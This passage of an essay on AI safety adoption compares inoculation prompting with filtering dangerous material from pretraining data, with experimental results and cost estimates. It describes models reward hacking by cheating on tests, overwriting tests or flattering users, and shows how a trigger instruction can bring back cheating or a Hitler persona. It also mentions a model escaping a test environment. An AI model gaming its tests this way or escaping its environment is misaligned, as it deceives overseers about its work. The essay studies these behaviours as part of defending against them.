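| 4. Find a benefit the adopter feels | Look for a gain that product teams would want anyway | Only safety staff ask for it, and use stops when they leave |
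| 5. Publish working code and a test | Include cases where the technique is likely to fail | Outsiders can't reproduce the result, or models pass and still misbehave in use |
| 6. Make it the default in shared training tools | Turn it on where it breaks nothing | Developers turn it off or stay on an old version |
| 7. Keep opt-outs narrow and recorded | Limit each one to a single training run, with a reason and an end date | Nobody can list the opt-outs |
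| 8. Require it last | Ask governments or customers to demand a result they can measure | Labs file the paperwork and their models behave as before |

If the price is too high or adopters feel no benefit, improving the technique will probably achieve more than campaigning for it.

### How inoculation prompting works

Developers often grade a model's work automatically during training. A coding model might earn a reward whenever its program passes a test, so it can learn to cheat by writing a program that just returns the answer the test expects. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It can lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts lying or giving dangerous advice in unrelated conversations.

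Better grading would help, but it can be expensive. Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the grading. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the prompts, then trained models on cheating answers as usual. The models learned to cheat when asked, so they cheated less when tested without the instruction.

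In a simpler example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The two groups tested the same idea separately and agreed on a name for it.

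### What the experiments found

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data, which taught models to cheat on coding tests, misjudge restaurant reviews, agree with users' wrong answers, and write abusive forum replies. The method reduced the bad behaviour in all four cases with little loss of the intended skill. In one coding experiment, every training example was a cheat, yet two of the four instructions tested left the model better at solving problems honestly than before training.

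Tan and colleagues found that a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described only malice in general.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested larger open models with an improved version of the method that mixes in clean examples. It measured how often each model cheated on new programming problems.

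| Model | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation | Trained with inoculation, when the user asks for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that a user can bring the behaviour back by typing something close to the training instruction. Part of this is ordinary instruction-following. Before any of this training, Gemma cheated 96.9% of the time when asked, but Qwen did so only 31.5% of the time.

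Labs also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The evidence for the technique is mixed there. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated almost every time during training but almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. Africa and Holmes cite another study that found only partial protection.

Developers also have to know which bad behaviour to expect, and small changes in wording matter. The method worked much less well when Wichers and colleagues told a model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's answer were correct. Their early results also suggested that the effect can fade with longer training.

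Anthropic appears to be the only leading lab that has said it uses the method. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 says the company used the method in its "highest-risk settings". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls it a "backup mitigation" for Claude Mythos Preview, alongside checks on training tasks and monitoring during training. Other labs may use it without saying so.

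### Getting labs to use inoculation prompting

The engineers who write training tasks at each lab must act, and their costs should be modest. If a lab has 300 kinds of task and an engineer needs half an hour to write and check an instruction for each, the work costs $22,500 at $150 an hour. A trial training run to test the instructions might cost ten times as much, so most of the cost is in testing, as with safetensors.

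Product teams have their own reason to want the method, because customers notice when a coding model passes the tests without solving the problem. Someone promoting the method could therefore start with the team responsible for coding.

The code is already public, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds two free test environments. In one, a coding model can overwrite its own tests. In the other, a medical chatbot earns part of its reward by flattering users. A lab could use both to compare inoculation with penalising the cheating. A good test should also include prompts that resemble the training instruction, since an inoculated model is most likely to fail on those.

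Making the technique a default is harder, because no single instruction suits every task. Instructions unrelated to the bad behaviour worked much worse in the experiments. A library such as Hugging Face's TRL could supply an instruction for each common problem, such as cheating on tests, add it during training and remove it afterwards. A default also has to be harmless when the training data is clean. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on their main measures in that case, although one model became worse at following instructions.

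A developer who opts out should do so for one task and record why. If many developers turn the instruction off for whole training runs just to silence a warning, the default has failed as PyTorch's did in some libraries. Any eventual requirement should concern how often a finished model cheats, so that labs can still replace the method with a better one.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

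Filtering a model's training data to remove material on how to make a dangerous virus should make the model worse at explaining how to make one. Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further so that it no longer refuses requests.

The main experiments looked at *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained with different combinations of filtering and later safeguards. Filtering was about as effective as existing safeguards added after pretraining at keeping out knowledge that stood in for biological-weapons expertise, and it used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

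The effects of data filtering also seem to last longer than those of safeguards added later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research on language models in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more compute than undoing later safeguards. Nobody had established whether the same was true of models trained on biological sequences, although the developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left many viral genomes or proteins out of the training data.

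A stronger method than filtering alone may be on the way. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and repeatedly pushed the model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining data to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

### What filtering costs

Filtering training data is cheap only if a lab does it before training. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million. Filtering first would add less than $1 million, but a lab that wanted to filter the data behind an existing model would have to repeat pretraining and spend another $100 million.

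Filtering can also remove a lot of useful text. Suppose 10,000 documents in a collection of 100 million are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 1% of the rest would discard about a million harmless documents and still miss 500 dangerous ones. A stricter filter would miss fewer dangerous documents but discard more harmless ones.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in October 2026, shows how this can work in a commercial product. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from training to avoid extending what freely available models could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved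 only 33.3%, so Moonshot's other improvements added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

One reason may be that the filtering came too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so filtering the new material couldn't remove what K3 already knew. Hacking also depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A filter probably works better against specialised facts than against a skill that a model can piece together from ordinary code.

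The cuts don't seem to have hurt ordinary coding much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A fairer comparison would be with the unfiltered version of the same model.

### Getting developers to filter

Planners need to persuade the people who assemble training data, including the publishers of public text collections. Current use of filtering is hard to measure because the word can refer to many different practices. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "safety filtering" among its data-processing steps, but outsiders can't tell from that phrase whether a particular kind of dangerous material has been removed. A useful count would include only developers who name what they removed and publish scores for models trained with and without that material.

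It is also hard to find a benefit that adopters would notice. Customers who defend computer networks may want the hacking knowledge that a filter removes. Moonshot had some outside reasons to be careful because K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. Other developers may not feel the same pressure.

Publishers of text collections could help most by making a filtered version the default download. Smaller developers would then get the protection without building a filter, and approved researchers could ask for the full version. If unofficial copies of the full version became more popular, the publishers would know that the default had failed. The accompanying test should measure how much retraining restores the knowledge that filtering removed, because a model that scores low on release day might regain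 that knowledge within a week if an attacker retrains it.

A mandate could eventually require developers of open-weight models to publish those results. It should apply to new pretraining runs, because forcing labs to retrain existing models by a deadline could cost far more than it was worth.

### Which technique will spread faster

The scoring rule from the software cases favours inoculation prompting.

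| | Noticeable gain | First adopter benefits | Few act for many | Under a day | Consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Filtering | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The point for taking under a day counts the time to add an instruction to one training task but not the time to test the finished model. Filtering's score of zero for benefit to the first adopter is also debatable. A developer that filters makes its own model less dangerous, but DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, so an attacker could use that model instead. Filtering would still trail if it got an extra point.

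Taken literally, the rule predicts that inoculation prompting will reach 90% of new use within about five years and that filtering will still be below 50% after ten. The predicted order is more reliable than the dates, because the rule underestimated how fast labs adopted human feedback. A large public collection with filtering on by default could also raise filtering's score by reducing each developer's work.

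The prediction can be tested at the end of 2028 by counting, for each technique, how many of the leading developers that hadn't documented it by December 2026 have since used it in a released model. If filtering, under the strict definition above, has gained at least as many developers as inoculation prompting, the prediction is wrong. Relying on public statements alone would bias the test toward filtering, because a lab has more reason to advertise a filter than to reveal the wording of its training prompts. Outside evaluators with access to the training process could settle the question by reporting whether each lab uses each technique, without giving details.

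### The danger of settling on a technique too early

Fast adoption may be a mistake if the technique is weak, as happened with the wireless encryption method WEP. If all labs use the same technique and test, they may also miss the same problem.

Inoculation prompting gives some grounds for this worry. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those answers. In most training runs, inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this rate to nearly zero. But when the researchers put that instruction back in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some of the models also claimed to be Hitler when told "When roleplaying, be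 funny!", and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the claim.

A lab that ran only the standard test would have thought the problem was solved, and so would any other lab that copied both the instruction and the test.

The danger is probably smaller in the kind of training that labs use. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the model learned from its own answers, as it would in reinforcement learning, repeating the training instruction produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. In the model trained on its own answers, harmless or opposite instructions no longer produced any misaligned replies. Experiments on today's models can't rule out that more capable ones will develop a general tendency to cheat that doesn't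 depend on the instruction.

Whether labs should use different techniques depends on how much damage one lab's failure could do. Suppose there are six labs and any technique has a 10% chance of missing a particular danger. If they all use the same technique, the chance that all six miss the danger is 10%. If they use six techniques that fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is one in a million, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Variety is better if other labs can notice and contain one lab's failure. If a single unsafe model could cause a disaster, a shared technique is safer, provided it is as good as the alternatives.

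Labs can also drop inoculation prompting from their next models without breaking anything, since nobody outside the labs depends on their training prompts. Researchers are already improving the method. Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented word, which developers remove from the finished model so that users can't type it. In their main tests, typing the original English instruction then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time, compared with 12% to 32% after the earlier version. The new version failed against flattery and harassment, and attackers with access to the model's weights could still recover some of the bad behaviour in two of the three models.

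The best way to limit the danger is to share tests more widely than methods. Labs could agree on what a model must not do and publish the prompts that got past their own safeguards, while using different techniques to pass the tests. Evaluators could keep some tests secret so that labs don't all train towards the same ones. If a shared tool includes a technique by default, its maintainers could also schedule regular reviews of that technique, perhaps every year, because better versions have appeared quickly.

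### When waiting is better

Waiting makes sense when a switch is expensive now but will soon be cheap. In the earlier example, a lab that plans to pretrain a new model in six months can filter its data then for under $1 million. Retraining the current model now would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than about $99 million of harm in the meantime.

Waiting also makes sense when a mistake would be permanent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a developer relying on a new filter should wait to publish the weights until outsiders have tried to restore the knowledge the filter removed. A lab that offers a model only through its own service can take more risks with a new technique, because it can withdraw the model.

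A lab should also hold off on a new technique if it would replace a safeguard that works. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting as a backup and still looks for training tasks that reward cheating. A lab that stopped fixing those tasks because it had inoculated its model could end up less safe than before. But if a lab keeps its other safeguards, inoculation prompting has little downside and is easy to drop, so the lab rarely gains much by waiting for a better version.
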